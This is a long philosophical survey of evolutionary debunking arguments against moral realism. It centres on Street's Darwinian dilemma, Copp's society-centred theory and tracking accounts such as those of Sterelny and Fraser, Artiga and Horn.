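How confident you should be in your moral judgements can depend heavily on how confident you are that being good is having N. Suppose, for illustration, that you are 60 per cent confident of this identity, and that your evolved judgements about which acts have N are right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that if the good is something unrelated to N, your judgements about what is good are right half the time, by chance. The probability that a given judgement is right is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is 0.77. Becoming infallible about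 N would raise this only to 0.8, whereas becoming 90 per cent confident of the identity, without getting better at recognising N, would raise it to about 0.91.

### Water and H₂O

Street's fifth step looks too demanding when we compare ethics with chemistry. A deer can find water without knowing that water is H₂O. Similarly, if being good is having N, a creature that notices N notices what is good, even if neither it nor its ancestors ever grasped the identity. We also know the composition of water, although selection never favoured anyone for knowing it. So the naturalist can deny that selection must have helped us grasp natural-normative identities, and say that we discovered them later, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O.

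Street can answer that chemists weigh, measure and look at things, so chemistry, like astrophysics, extends abilities that selection gave us for dealing with our physical surroundings.

Chemists can also discover that an identity they accept is wrong. In the early nineteenth century, John Dalton assigned water one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen because he assumed that the simplest combination was the likeliest. An electric current splits water into two volumes of hydrogen for every volume of oxygen, and anyone can measure those volumes without having a view about what water is. Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of gas, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. Someone who accepts both the measurement and Avogadro's proposal must reject Dalton's formula.

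It is hard to find anything in ethics that works like the measuring tube. The best candidates are moral explanations of large social events. Sinclair mentions the claim that injustices suffered by the working classes caused the revolution of 1917, and the abstract of *Moral Explanations* mentions the claim that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise. Suppose a naturalist says that injustice consists in leaving many people's basic needs unmet while others have plenty, and historians find that such societies have more revolts. A monarchist who thinks that injustice consists in disobeying one's rightful superiors can agree that deprivation causes revolts and add that the revolts are unjust. Both sides can therefore accept the same evidence about what deprivation does and still disagree about whether it is unjust.

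The naturalist can reply that chemists, too, had to agree that water was the liquid that fills rivers and quenches thirst before they could investigate what it was made of. Perhaps we can pick out morality in the same way, by what it does. Isserow (2023), in *Naturalizing Moral Naturalism*, explains that naturalists often begin with a function of morality, such as stabilising cooperation or making flourishing societies possible. Which rules best serve that function is then an open empirical question. The most developed view of this type is Copp's society-centred theory, on which moral truth depends on the code that would best serve a society's needs.

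This gives ethics an empirical check if everyone agrees on the function of moral codes. But people who care about N and people who care about M may accept that moral codes stabilise cooperation and still disagree about whether cooperation should include outsiders. A naturalist who builds concern for outsiders into the function relies on a moral judgement that the other side rejects. If she leaves it out, the code that best serves the function may allow people to treat outsiders badly.

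The comparison with water also makes moral disagreement harder to explain. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet on which the clear liquid in the rivers is a compound other than H₂O. When people there call this liquid "water", they aren't wrong about our water, because their word refers to something else. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the example to ethics by imagining a *Moral Twin Earth*, where a different natural property guides people's use of moral words. If "good" works like "water", the people there are not disagreeing with us, though most of us think they are. Horn (2014), in *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, doubts that people who disagree about fundamental moral questions refer to the same property.

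A naturalist who wants to learn which natural properties are identical to normative ones, the way chemists learned that water is H2O, can therefore end up with the rigidified view. If she insists that we and the people on Moral Twin Earth disagree about a single property, "good" must refer to something other than whatever guides each community's use of the word. She then needs to explain what it refers to and how anyone could find out.

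### Would natural facts have moral authority?

Joyce has a different reason for rejecting natural-normative identities. He believes moral judgements attribute what he calls *practical clout* to their subject matter. Adams (2007), in *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*, summarises this as the idea that moral requirements are supposed to be inescapable and to have authority over people whatever their goals. If you tell a man he ought to feed his child and he replies that he doesn't care about the child, we don't think this excuses him. Joyce thinks no natural fact has this kind of authority. The child's hunger is a natural fact, but by itself it seems to give a reason only to someone who cares about the child or about something else that feeding the child would achieve. If Joyce is right, the fact that our ancestors noticed hunger doesn't show that they noticed anything moral.

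Naturalists have answered this in two ways. *Question authority* (2010) defends a moral naturalism without clout and argues that realists can accept almost everything else in Joyce's account of morality. Ordinary people may believe that morality has clout, but they could be wrong about that and still be right that cruelty is immoral. People once assumed that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer's motion. Einstein showed that it does, but people didn't conclude that no events are simultaneous. Joyce would say that a moral requirement without clout is more like a witch without magical powers. If no woman ever had magical powers, there were no witches, even if some women dressed in black and kept cats. Whether morality without clout still counts as morality depends on how central clout is to our concept of it, and people may not have a settled view about that.

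Isserow answers that natural facts have enough authority, at least for human beings. She grants that someone who cares about nothing that morality promotes might have no reason to be moral. Her example is David Hume's "sensible knave", who behaves well only when it benefits him. But she thinks that "human beings have reason to be moral" is true in the way that "elephants care for their young" is true. Some elephants don't, but there is a deep explanation of why elephants generally do. Their calves mature slowly and depend on milk for years, and mothers usually have one calf at a time, so natural selection favors giving each calf a lot of care. Isserow thinks that equally deep facts about human psychology and social life give nearly all of us reasons to be moral.

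The naturalists Isserow has in mind are realists about morality, because they think cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it. But they are antirealists about reasons in Street's sense, because they think a person's reasons, including any reason to avoid cruelty, depend on her desires. This changes what Street's dilemma can show about them. If evolution had made us care about other things, we would have had different reasons, so it is no coincidence that our evolved concerns and our reasons match. Street could accept much of this. She would say that these naturalists have kept the word "wrong" for a natural property and given up the kind of independent value she was arguing against.

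Joyce has since offered further arguments that there are no moral facts. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, Jaquet (2025) criticises one of them for assuming that the world contains only physical facts. A naturalist such as Copp needn't accept that assumption, because he counts a fact as natural if we can learn about it through experience, whether or not it belongs to physics.

### If morality had evolved differently

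In *Reductionist Moral Realism and the Contingency of Moral Evolution* (2016), Max Barkhausen raises a further objection to naturalists who identify moral facts with natural ones. He argues that they can explain why our moral beliefs are reliable only by accepting repugnant conclusions about what is right and wrong.

Suppose a naturalist explains our reliability by saying that "right" refers to whatever natural property our evolved moral judgements respond to. The explanation works equally well for Darwin's imagined hive-bee people, so they speak truly when they call it right to kill their fertile daughters. The naturalist can say they are mistaken if she holds that "right" refers to the same property in their language as in ours. But then she needs to explain why evolution led us to the correct property and would have led them to the wrong one.

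Naturalists can answer that what is right depends on a creature's needs. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* defends an Aristotelian version of this view, on which a morally good human being is one who is good *as a human being*. The natural properties of human beings fix the reference of our moral words, so two populations that share all the relevant natural facts can't differ in what is morally good. *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology* describes naturalistic moral realists as believing that human nature and what makes human life go well determine what is right. On these views, evolution shaped our beliefs about how to live and also made us creatures for whom some ways of living are better than others.

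The hive-bee people's way of life would then not make it right for a human mother to kill her daughter. This makes the conclusion less repugnant, though some will still object that the daughters have an interest in staying alive, whatever their species.

The answer works less well for beings more like us. Imagine humans with exactly our needs whose history left them much more hostile to outsiders, and who sincerely believe it is right to enslave outsiders. The naturalist can't excuse them by saying they have different needs. Isserow argues that naturalists can distinguish perverse moral codes from legitimate ones on principled grounds, and here the obvious ground is that slavery leaves the slaves' needs unmet. That would show these people are mistaken, whatever they feel about outsiders. But the slaveholders may agree that the slaves' needs go unmet and deny that those needs count. To answer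 them, the naturalist has to explain why moral truth depends on everyone's needs, not just those of one's own society.

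## Does Copp's theory explain how evolved moral beliefs approximate the truth?

On David Copp's society-centred theory, what is right or wrong in a society depends on which moral code would best serve that society's needs. In *Darwinian Skepticism about Moral Realism* (2008), Copp uses the theory to argue against Street that evolution left humans with roughly true moral beliefs. Street answered in *Reply to Copp*. In *Entre Cila e Caríbdis*, Barbosa (2019) sets out both sides and agrees with Street about the theory's main weakness.

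### What makes a moral claim true

In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, Copp takes the point of morality to be helping people who live together get along, deal with the difficulties they share and cooperate, so that they can meet their needs and flourish. He thinks they need a shared moral code to do this, and that some codes would help them more than others.

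Copp then distinguishes moral claims from moral standards. "Torture is wrong" is a claim, so people can believe it and it can be true or false. "Do not torture anyone!" expresses a standard. You can follow a standard or feel guilty about breaking it, but you can't believe it, and it is neither true nor false. On his view, a basic moral claim is true if and only if a corresponding standard has a certain status.

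Copp models his account of moral truth on etiquette. "It is impolite to wear a hat indoors" is true if the rule against wearing hats indoors has the right status. Copp suggests that a rule of etiquette has this status where people conventionally accept it, because following local conventions makes social life more comfortable and pleasant. He doesn't think convention is enough for morality. On his view, a moral standard has the right status for a society if it belongs to the code whose general acceptance there would best enable the society to meet its needs and further its non-moral values.

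Copp holds that all societies have the same needs, though they have to meet them in different circumstances. He also argues that a society can meet its own needs only if it enables its members to meet theirs, so the best code has to help people get things like food and protection from violence. A society's moral values don't count in determining which code is best. If they did, a society might make persecution right simply by valuing racial purity. Non-moral values do count, but Copp thinks societies generally don't have any.

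A whole society can therefore be wrong about morality. Copp imagines one whose members firmly reject birth control, although a code that permits it would serve their society better. Birth control would be permissible there, whatever they think. This makes Copp a realist by the test Street applies to naturalists. On his theory, cruelty would still be wrong if people came to enjoy it but their society's needs stayed the same.

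Copp's theory still allows moral truth to vary between societies. He compares wrongness to weight, which depends on gravity, so the same object has different weights on Earth and Mars. Similarly, an act is wrong only relative to a society, and societies in different circumstances may need different rules. It is an empirical question whether any rule, such as a ban on torture, belongs to every society's best code, though Copp finds it plausible that some rules do.

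In his 1995 book *Morality, Normativity, and Society*, Copp defined the best code as the one the society would be rational to choose. He later dropped rational choice from this definition, partly because it relied on a standard of rationality that would need its own justification. The change also helps him against debunkers, who could have asked why we should trust our evolved belief that it is rational to meet our needs.

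### From natural selection to moral belief

Copp accepts that selection influenced what people believe about right and wrong. As Barbosa reports, he describes the process in four stages:

1. Natural selection gave our ancestors dispositions to form attitudes that led to adaptive behaviour.
2. These dispositions influenced which concepts our ancestors developed and which judgements they were ready to make.
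3. As a result, people tend to form certain basic moral beliefs without reflecting.
4. Culture spread some norms more widely than others, especially norms that promote stability, peace and cooperation.

For the last stage, Copp draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thinks humans evolved a capacity for *normative governance*, which lets them learn shared norms and hold themselves to them. Kitcher suggests this capacity held groups together by counteracting selfish and antisocial desires.

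Street could accept all four stages. None of them requires anyone's moral beliefs to have been true, and together they amount to her adaptive link account with some cultural history added. Copp agrees that this is roughly how our moral beliefs arose. He then argues that a process like this would have led us towards the truth:

1. Selection favoured attitudes that led people to cooperate.
2. Culture spread norms that reinforced these attitudes.
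3. A society whose members share such norms is better able to meet its needs.
4. Moral claims are true when the corresponding standards belong to the code that best serves a society's needs.
5. So the moral beliefs that evolution and culture encouraged tend to be approximately true.
6. Reflection can bring them closer to the truth.

The fourth step is the society-centred theory, and without it the first three say nothing about moral truth.

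*Darwinian Normative Skepticism* criticises two realist replies to Street. In one, the realist claims that there was selection *for* reliable moral dispositions, and in the other only that there was selection *of* them. Elliott Sober explained this difference with a toy that sorts balls by size through a series of holes. Only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects *for* smallness, and the result is a selection *of* green balls. On Copp's account, selection and culture sorted attitudes largely by how well they supported cooperation, and true beliefs came through as the green balls did. It is a coincidence that the small balls are green, but Copp's theory explains why supporting cooperation and being true are linked, because on his view moral truth depends on what enables people to live and work together.

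Like other naturalists, Copp can answer Street's point about parsimony, because facts about how norms affect societies are already part of the evolutionary explanation. He adds that the best evolutionary explanation of our ability to form beliefs about the Big Bang doesn't assume that those beliefs are true, but nobody concludes from this that there was no Big Bang.

### How close to the truth?

Copp requires only that our moral beliefs "do well enough in tracking the moral truth" (quoted in Horn, *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*) for reflection to be able to correct distorting influences. He calls this *quasi-tracking*, and it doesn't require evolution to have given us correct beliefs on every moral question.

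A calculation with invented numbers shows why the starting point matters. Suppose you settle each moral question by going with the majority of five independent intuitions. If each intuition is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only about 32 per cent of the time, so the method makes you less reliable. Copp therefore needs evolution to have left us with intuitions that are right more often than not. He also needs their errors to be fairly independent, since intuitions that share a bias will be wrong together.

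Another difficulty is that a moral code can serve a society well without resembling the best code. Driving on the left prevents collisions as well as driving on the right does, although the two rules are opposites. Similarly, two moral codes might both keep the peace and feed almost everyone, though one requires parents to care for disabled infants and the other allows parents to abandon them. If the first serves the society slightly better, then on Copp's theory people who accept the second are badly mistaken about infants, even though their code works nearly as well. Copp has to show that codes that work nearly as well as the best one also have similar content, and the evolutionary explanation doesn't show this.

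Norms can also spread for reasons that have little to do with a society's needs, as when rulers enforce deference because it benefits them. But Copp has an answer to McKay, who argued that when culture spreads a moral belief because it makes societies richer, the spread has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. If moral truth depends on what enables a society to meet its needs, and richer societies are better able to meet theirs, then the belief's spread is related to its truth.

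### Keeping promises

The theory works best for judgements about cooperation within a society. David Hume imagined two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but whoever helps first has to trust the other to return the favour. If neither trusts the other, both lose their crops.

People who kept their word, and resented those who didn't, would have received more help. Groups that shared a norm of promise-keeping could also organise more work that requires people to contribute at different times, so the norm had a good chance of spreading. On Copp's theory, the belief that people ought to keep their promises is true if a standard requiring this belongs to the code that best serves their society. Such a standard very probably belongs to that code, because a society whose members can't rely on one another's word will struggle to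 organise such work. The usefulness of keeping promises therefore explains why people believe they ought to keep them and, on Copp's theory, also makes the belief true.

The evolved belief may still be only approximately true. Selection would mostly have favoured keeping promises to partners who could retaliate or refuse to help again. The best code probably also protects the old and the sick, who may have nothing to offer in return, and it probably allows someone who promised to hide a murderer's weapon to break that promise. People can make such refinements by thinking about why promises matter, which is the sort of correction Copp expects from reflection.

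### Hostility to outsiders

Hostility to outsiders was probably adaptive too, as Street argues. But Copp can say that the moral beliefs behind this hostility are mostly false. Wars kill people, destroy crops and interrupt trade, so societies usually meet their needs better when they are at peace with their neighbours. A code that required people to attack outsiders whenever they could would not be the best one, even if hostility once helped individuals leave more descendants. So Copp has not simply defined moral truth as whatever selection favoured.

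Reflection might correct these beliefs. Someone who values peace at home and keeps her promises to foreign traders already has convictions that count against attacking the traders' village. But people can also use reflection to defend their hostility, for example by persuading themselves that outsiders can't be trusted. Copp needs the corrective kind of reflection to be more successful in the long run.

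A powerful society that can raid a weak neighbour at little risk is harder for Copp to deal with. If the raiders bring back slaves, he could count the slaves as members of the raiders' society, so that a code that ignored their needs would serve that society badly. But if the raiders take only grain and leave their neighbours to starve, the raids are wrong relative to the neighbours' society, yet they help the raiders' society meet its needs, so it isn't obvious that they are wrong relative to that one.

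Copp could treat the two groups as a single larger society because they have regular contact. But he would need a reason to draw the boundary there, and if the reason is that the neighbours matter morally, he is assuming something the theory should explain. He could instead argue that raiding always makes a society less secure in the long run. But then whether starving the neighbours was wrong, relative to the raiders' society, would depend on whether the raiders eventually suffered for it.

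### A society like a hive

Darwin's hive-bee people believe that mothers should kill their fertile daughters. If a second fertile female would split their society into two groups, each too small to survive, the code that best serves their society might include this rule. If so, on Copp's theory, their belief is true relative to their society, and our belief that mothers should protect their daughters is true relative to ours. The two beliefs don't contradict each other, just as an object can have one weight on Mars and another on Earth.

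Like other naturalists who appeal to a creature's needs, Copp can therefore say that selection led both populations towards the truth, which answers Bogardus's Argument from Symmetry. But if humans with our needs acquired the hive people's attitudes, killing their daughters would still be wrong.

The hive people can also be mistaken. If fertile daughters could leave and found new hives, a code that sent them away might serve the society better than one that had them killed. Mothers who killed their daughters would then be acting wrongly by the standard that applies to their society, however sure they felt.

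Suppose a human visitor could save one of the daughters. Stopping the mother might be right relative to the visitor's society and wrong relative to the hive. The visitor still has to decide what to do, and she can know all the facts about both societies' needs without knowing which code she has reason to follow.

### Do the best rules give anyone a reason?

Street's reply to Copp is about reasons of this kind. According to Barbosa, Street presents Copp with a new dilemma by asking whether the society-centred theory implies anything about how we have reason to live.

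Suppose Copp holds that people have reason to follow the code that best serves their society, whatever their attitudes. Street objects that he has then only restated the coincidence he was supposed to explain. He claims that evolution led us to think we have reason to cooperate, and that we independently do have reason to cooperate, but he hasn't explained why the two should agree.

If the theory is instead neutral about reasons, it only describes what moral codes do. Street compares this to explaining the function of table manners, apartheid, or the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South. A historian can work out which rules best served apartheid without thinking that anyone had a reason to obey them. Similarly, someone could agree that a rule belongs to the code that best serves her society and still ask whether she has any reason to follow it.

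Street concludes that Copp's view is "not normative realist in the sense targeted by the Darwinian Dilemma", as quoted by angra mainyu, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum. She adds that views like his fail to show that moral requirements are "objectively binding". The commenter doesn't see this as a problem for moral realism, since there could be facts about which acts are wrong even if acting wrongly isn't always irrational. Tizenberg (2015), in *Darwinism and Moral Realism*, also thinks Copp's view escapes the dilemma, but denies that the society-centred theory justifies quasi-tracking.

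Part of the disagreement is about the word "realism". Copp defines moral realism by four claims: there are moral properties, some things have them, moral words ascribe them, and moral assertions express beliefs. None of these claims is about reasons or independence from attitudes, so he can be a realist in his own sense even if Street's dilemma was never meant for views like his.

Copp can't comfortably accept that his theory is neutral, though. In the same article, he writes that moral beliefs concern what we must do regardless of what we value. In *Morality in a Natural World*, he even accepts that we should abandon moral naturalism if someone showed that it can't accommodate the normativity of moral thought.

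In the article on natural law, Copp answers that morality has authority because it is a system of rules that enables people to live together in thriving communities, and that it needs no further source of authority. He thinks that whether it is rational to be moral is a question about how two kinds of standards are related. Morality's authority doesn't depend on the answer, in his view, just as rationality's authority doesn't depend on whether moral people are always rational. He admits that this is a "dogmatic and oversimplified" statement of his position. In *Moral Naturalism and Three Grades of Normativity*, Copp distinguishes stronger and weaker senses in which morality might be normative, and is provisionally optimistic that naturalists can account for them.

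Suppose one of Hume's farmers has had help with his harvest and is about to leave the district for good. On Copp's theory, it is wrong for him to break his promise to help in return, and he can know this. It is a separate question whether he has a reason to keep the promise if he doesn't care about anything that keeping it would achieve. If we are sure that he does have a reason, Street can ask how evolution would have led us to that kind of truth. So Copp's answer may protect our knowledge that breaking the promise is wrong, but not the conviction that everyone has a reason to avoid doing wrong.

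### Does Copp assume what he needs to prove?

Copp also faces the objection that he relies on his own moral intuitions, whose reliability is in doubt. *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument* attributes this objection to Street. To show that evolved beliefs are close to the truth, Copp needs a theory of what the truth is. If we accept his society-centred theory because it agrees with our conviction that torture is wrong, we are using evolved beliefs to support the theory and then using the theory to support evolved beliefs.

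Horn thinks an account like Copp's, which he calls *indirect tracking*, is the realist's best option, but that every argument for it begs the question. Suppose you discover that a cult leader has brainwashed you into accepting supernatural beliefs that he formed in visions while taking a new Miracle Drug. You can't check whether the visions are reliable by comparing them with your own beliefs about the supernatural, because those beliefs came from the visions and would agree with them either way. Horn notes that Copp makes a similar point.

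A realist may reply that we can't show our senses to be reliable without using them either. Biologists who explain why evolution gave us good eyesight rely on what they see. Horn agrees that both perceptual and moral judgements start with some justification, but he thinks moral judgements lose it when we learn where they came from. He uses another case to show how perceptual judgements could lose it too. In this case, God tells you that a demon causes all your perceptions, but not whether the demon wants to deceive you. You might reason that your experiences fit Newton's laws, that real objects roughly obey those laws, and that the demon is therefore not misleading you much. This reasoning is unconvincing because your evidence for Newton's laws came from the demon.

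Copp can point out that the demon produces your experience of a tree without any tree playing a part, whereas selection and culture responded to whether norms helped people cooperate. If the society-centred theory is true, the facts that make moral beliefs true helped to produce those beliefs. But we would have to know that the theory is true to know that we are better off than the demon's victim.

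In 2019 Copp returned to the charge that his quasi-tracking reply begs the question. He argued that whether a reply begs the question depends on the context in which someone offers it. He thinks his reply doesn't beg the question in every context, and neither do third-factor replies, which also rely on substantive evaluative claims. He also asked whether Street's own antirealist response to the debunking argument begs the question.

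For example, suppose someone who accepts the society-centred theory learns of the Darwinian dilemma and wonders whether evolution gives her a reason to abandon her view. Copp can tell her that, on her own view, evolution would have led people roughly towards the moral truth. This doesn't beg the question, because she already accepts the theory. But someone already convinced that realists can't trust their moral judgements will ask how Copp knows the theory is true, and he can't appeal to those judgements to answer her. Copp discusses separately what anyone could say to such a person.

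Morton (2019) argues that many realists beg the question when they rely on substantive moral claims in replying to debunkers, but that naturalists do not. Copp might add that his theory is not itself a moral claim, because it is about what makes moral claims true. This would help him only if he has evidence for the theory that doesn't come from our moral convictions.

### What a conditional explanation can achieve

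Copp argues that if the society-centred theory is true, evolution has made our moral beliefs roughly reliable. This conditional explanation is enough to answer Street's claim that a realist who asserts a relation between evolutionary influences and moral truth must accept the tracking account. Copp describes a different relation that is compatible with Street's evolutionary explanation, so a moral realist can accept that explanation without treating the match between belief and truth as luck.

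However, the conditional is not evidence that the theory is true, because other theories support similar conditionals. On a *conquest-centred theory*, for example, moral truth depends on the code that would best enable a society to defeat its rivals. Selection and culture probably spread many norms that helped groups fight, such as loyalty, courage and hostility to outsiders. So if the conquest-centred theory is true, our evolved beliefs are roughly reliable too. Both theories imply that people should keep promises to members of their own society, but they differ on whether attacking peaceful neighbours is wrong.

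Most people would reject the conquest-centred theory because they are sure that winning wars is not what makes an act right. But a debunker will say that evolution influenced this conviction too. Copp could appeal instead to anthropological evidence about what moral codes do. Curry and colleagues' surveys of cooperative norms fit his view that moral codes help people live together, although one of the norms they found was bravery, which also helps societies win wars.

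Even conclusive evidence about the function of moral codes would not show that the codes that serve it best are closest to the truth. People may read horoscopes for comfort, but the most comforting horoscope need not be the most accurate. Copp can reply that horoscopes are predictions, whereas moral claims are about which standards have authority. He then has to show that a standard has authority because it serves a society's needs, a claim Street doubts.

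The conditional is more useful to someone who already has some confidence in the theory. Suppose she is 50 per cent confident in Copp's theory and 20 per cent confident in the conquest-centred theory. She gives the remaining 30 per cent to the possibility that moral truth has nothing to do with either, in which case she thinks any given judgement is as likely to be true as false. The judgement that she should keep promises to members of her society is true on both theories, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15, or 0.85. The judgement that it is wrong to attack peaceful neighbours is true on Copp's theory and false on the other, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.15, or 0.65. She should therefore be most confident in the judgements that are true on both theories. But she also needs a reason to favour Copp's theory over its rival at the start, and if her only reason is that conquest strikes her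 as wrong, a debunker can ask where that reaction came from.

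## Could selection or social learning have favoured true moral beliefs?

Copp accepts that moral beliefs spread because they helped people cooperate, and argues that many of them are roughly true as a result. Other naturalists go further and defend the tracking account, which Street rejected as bad science. They claim that people came to accept some moral beliefs *because* they were true. If this holds for even part of morality, a realist can explain our ability to judge that part correctly in the way most people explain eyesight, by saying that we have the ability because getting things right was useful.

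### Facts about cooperation

In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) start from the fact that some ways of living together make cooperation worthwhile and others ruin it. If forty families share an irrigation canal and each takes all the water it wants, the families at the far end get none and stop helping to clear the silt, and eventually the canal fails. If the families take turns and everyone has to help clear the silt, the canal keeps running. Whether a rule keeps the canal running doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the rule.

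On Sterelny and Fraser's view, a moral maxim such as "take only your share" is true if it belongs to a near-optimal package of norms. A group that adopted such a package would gain a lot from cooperating, and the gains would be spread well enough for people to go on cooperating. Groups that differ in size or way of life may need different packages, and several packages may suit one group about equally well. The view resembles Copp's society-centred theory, but Sterelny and Fraser add that facts about cooperation helped to cause moral beliefs.

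They suggest two reasons why selection would have favoured people who recognised these facts. First, much of what a person gained from cooperation depended on others choosing her as a partner, and the most reliable way to look trustworthy was often to be trustworthy. Second, human groups became too complicated to settle every question about property or family duty as it came up. People began to rely on default arrangements and to resent anyone who broke them, so those who accepted the defaults did better.

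This makes morality a version of prudence. Fair cooperation is usually in a person's interest, and selection gave us a commitment to it that we can't switch off when it isn't in our interest. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that if moral facts have any objective authority, it is only this commitment, which is much weaker than Joyce's practical clout.

### Between water and witches

Philosophers often ask whether science vindicates an everyday way of thinking or shows it was a mistake. Sterelny and Fraser think many cases fall in between.

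| Way of thinking | What people got right | What they got wrong or didn't know | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | They could recognise it and knew a lot about it | Its chemical composition | Vindicated: water is H₂O |
| Ancient astronomy | They used the sky to navigate, tell the time and follow the seasons | They counted the sun and moon as planets, but not the Earth | Mixed |
| Malaria in early modern Europe | They connected it with wetlands and treated it with quinine | They blamed vapours from swamps | Mixed |
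| Fish taboos in some Amazonian tribes | Pregnant women avoided fish that contain high levels of toxins | They could not identify the toxins in other foods | Little vindication |
| Witch-hunting | Nothing that served the witch-hunters' own aims | There were no witches | Error |

Ancient astronomy ranks above the fish taboo because it helped people in many different situations, and because people's beliefs about the sky depended on what the sky was like. If day length had been related to the seasons in some other way, people would have noticed, and plans based on the beliefs they actually held would have failed. The details of witch theory didn't matter to any benefit it had. Sterelny and Fraser greatly doubt that hunting witches brought communities together, but if it did, persecuting people as alien zombies would have worked just as well.

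Sterelny and Fraser think moral thought is most like ancient astronomy. Moral thought responds to real features of social life, but people have mixed it up with origin myths, odd ideas about purity and the interests of local elites. Norms also serve purposes unrelated to truth, such as showing who belongs to the group. So they expect to vindicate some moral beliefs, revise others and discard the rest. They suggest that norms may have tracked cooperation better among foragers, who were fairly equal and knew what others in the group were doing, than in the first states.

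Sterelny and Fraser acknowledge that the comparison with astronomy makes moral beliefs look too reliable in one respect. People were under no special pressure to share their neighbours' mistakes about the planets, except where astronomy became entangled with religion or magic. But in a community that forbids men and women to talk to each other, someone who sees nothing wrong with such conversations will seem strange and unreliable, and people may think him immoral just for his opinion. He therefore has good reason to adopt the local view even if it is false.

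### How a true norm might spread

Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways in which people could come to accept norms that support cooperation:

1. **Emotion.** A child shares her food, sees that this pleases her friend, and feels pleased herself. She notices the pattern, so a norm of sharing is easier for her to learn.
2. **Observation.** People who live among groups with different norms can see how the others' lives go, for example whether they help one another or lose friends to feuds.
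3. **Cultural group selection.** Communities whose norms keep the peace do better than others, and their norms spread.

Observation helps the realist most, because it resembles ordinary learning from evidence. The emotional route depends on feelings that evolved through selection. Sterelny and Fraser think these feelings usually lead people towards good norms because our species has a long history of selection for cooperation, but a debunker will reply that the same history made people hostile to outsiders.

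Philip Kitcher contrasts moral judgement with a physicist's reading of a photograph of particle tracks. The physicist knows the theory that explains why the tracks are good evidence, but most people can't similarly explain why their moral reactions are evidence of anything. Sterelny and Fraser reply that Linnaeus and his successors were quite good at classifying plants and animals long before anyone had a theory of why their methods worked.

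Their account also implies that our moral beliefs would have been different if cooperation had worked differently. They claim that people came to accept that cruelty is wrong partly because it is true, which helps explain why crowds no longer gather for public executions. They conjecture that we would have felt differently about cruelty if stable cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishments.

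Naturalists who think moral beliefs track the truth expect the tracking to be imperfect, so a few harmful norms would not refute them. Almost any historical record might therefore fit a "mixed" verdict. But they also hold that true and false moral beliefs must tend to have different histories, and this is testable. Suppose researchers followed the norms of a few hundred neighbouring communities and found that people copied the richest or most warlike community whether or not its norms helped anyone to cooperate. That would be strong evidence against the naturalists' account. It would also count against the account if norms stayed the same when the conditions for cooperation changed.

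### Three objections to tracking

Most philosophers who write about evolution and ethics reject the idea that selection tracked moral truth. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three standard objections to this idea fail. He doesn't try to show that tracking happened, since he would first have to show that there are moral facts.

One objection is that the adaptive link account is simpler than the tracking account, because it explains our moral judgements without moral facts. Artiga answers that Street's dilemma is about what follows *if realism is true*, so both accounts can assume that moral facts exist. A critic who rejects this assumption is only repeating the old complaint that realists believe in more things than antirealists do. He adds that a naturalist's moral facts may be social facts that everyone already accepts.

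The first of these answers is too quick, because someone can grant that there are moral facts without granting that they influenced human evolution. In the same way, someone can agree that Jupiter exists but deny that its position explains a person's bad temper. Artiga's point about social facts is better, but only naturalists can use it.

Another objection is that moral facts don't seem able to affect anyone's survival. Artiga replies that realists already had to explain how moral facts can have effects, and that several have tried. For example, if the wrongness of an act consists in natural facts that have effects, then its wrongness has effects too. Critics can't rely on this objection until they show that all such explanations fail.

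Artiga thinks the third objection is the strongest. According to this objection, "We believe that we have duties to our children because we do have them" hardly explains anything, whereas the adaptive link account describes how the belief changed parents' behaviour and why this helped their children survive. Artiga replies that the two explanations don't compete.

Street says that grasping moral truths would not by itself have helped our ancestors, but detecting something does not help any animal unless it affects what the animal does. Cockroaches and crickets, for example, have hairs on their rear ends that respond to moving air. When a predator approaches, the hairs activate neurons that make the insect flee in the opposite direction. Detecting predators would be useless to an insect that stayed where it was. To explain why this mechanism evolved, we have to mention both that the neurons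 were often active when a predator was near and that their activity made the insect flee. Moral beliefs may likewise have spread both because they were true and because of what they led people to do.

Artiga takes this picture from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which what a mental state represents depends on its evolved function. On Fred Dretske's version, a state may begin to represent something only after selection has favoured its effects. Suppose a neuron is active when predators are near, and by chance it becomes connected to the muscles used for fleeing. Selection preserves the connection, which gives the neuron the function of indicating predators. The neuron's accuracy as a representation can't explain why selection preserved the connection, because the neuron wasn't yet a representation. Artiga argues that moral beliefs may likewise have come to track moral facts, even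 if Street is right about why they spread.

These arguments show that the adaptive link account doesn't rule out tracking. But we know what the insect's neurons track because fleeing would waste energy if there were no predators. For parental care, the corresponding facts are about what children need, and Street can agree that selection tracked those needs. It tracked a *duty* to care for children only if the duty consists in such facts, and Artiga offers no argument that it does.

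### Horn's objection to the missing premise

Horn argues that realists can't supply this premise. He distinguishes three ways evolution might be related to moral truth. He calls the tracking account *direct tracking*. On *indirect tracking*, the kind of account Copp gives, selection favoured certain moral beliefs for reasons other than their truth, but they are mostly true anyway. On the *distortion* hypothesis, the moral beliefs that selection favoured are not positively correlated with the truth.

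Horn illustrates indirect tracking with a hedonist who believes that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Pain usually indicates injury, so creatures that believed pain is bad would have tended to avoid danger and live longer. Selection therefore favoured this belief, which is true if pain really is bad.

The hedonist's explanation depends on the premise that pain is bad, which is one of the beliefs in doubt. Horn thinks such a belief, as in his demon case, has already lost its initial justification, because we have accepted an account of its origin that rules out direct tracking and gives us no reason to favour indirect tracking over distortion. He thinks this is true even if evolution was only one strong influence among several, as long as we can't tell which moral beliefs it didn't influence.

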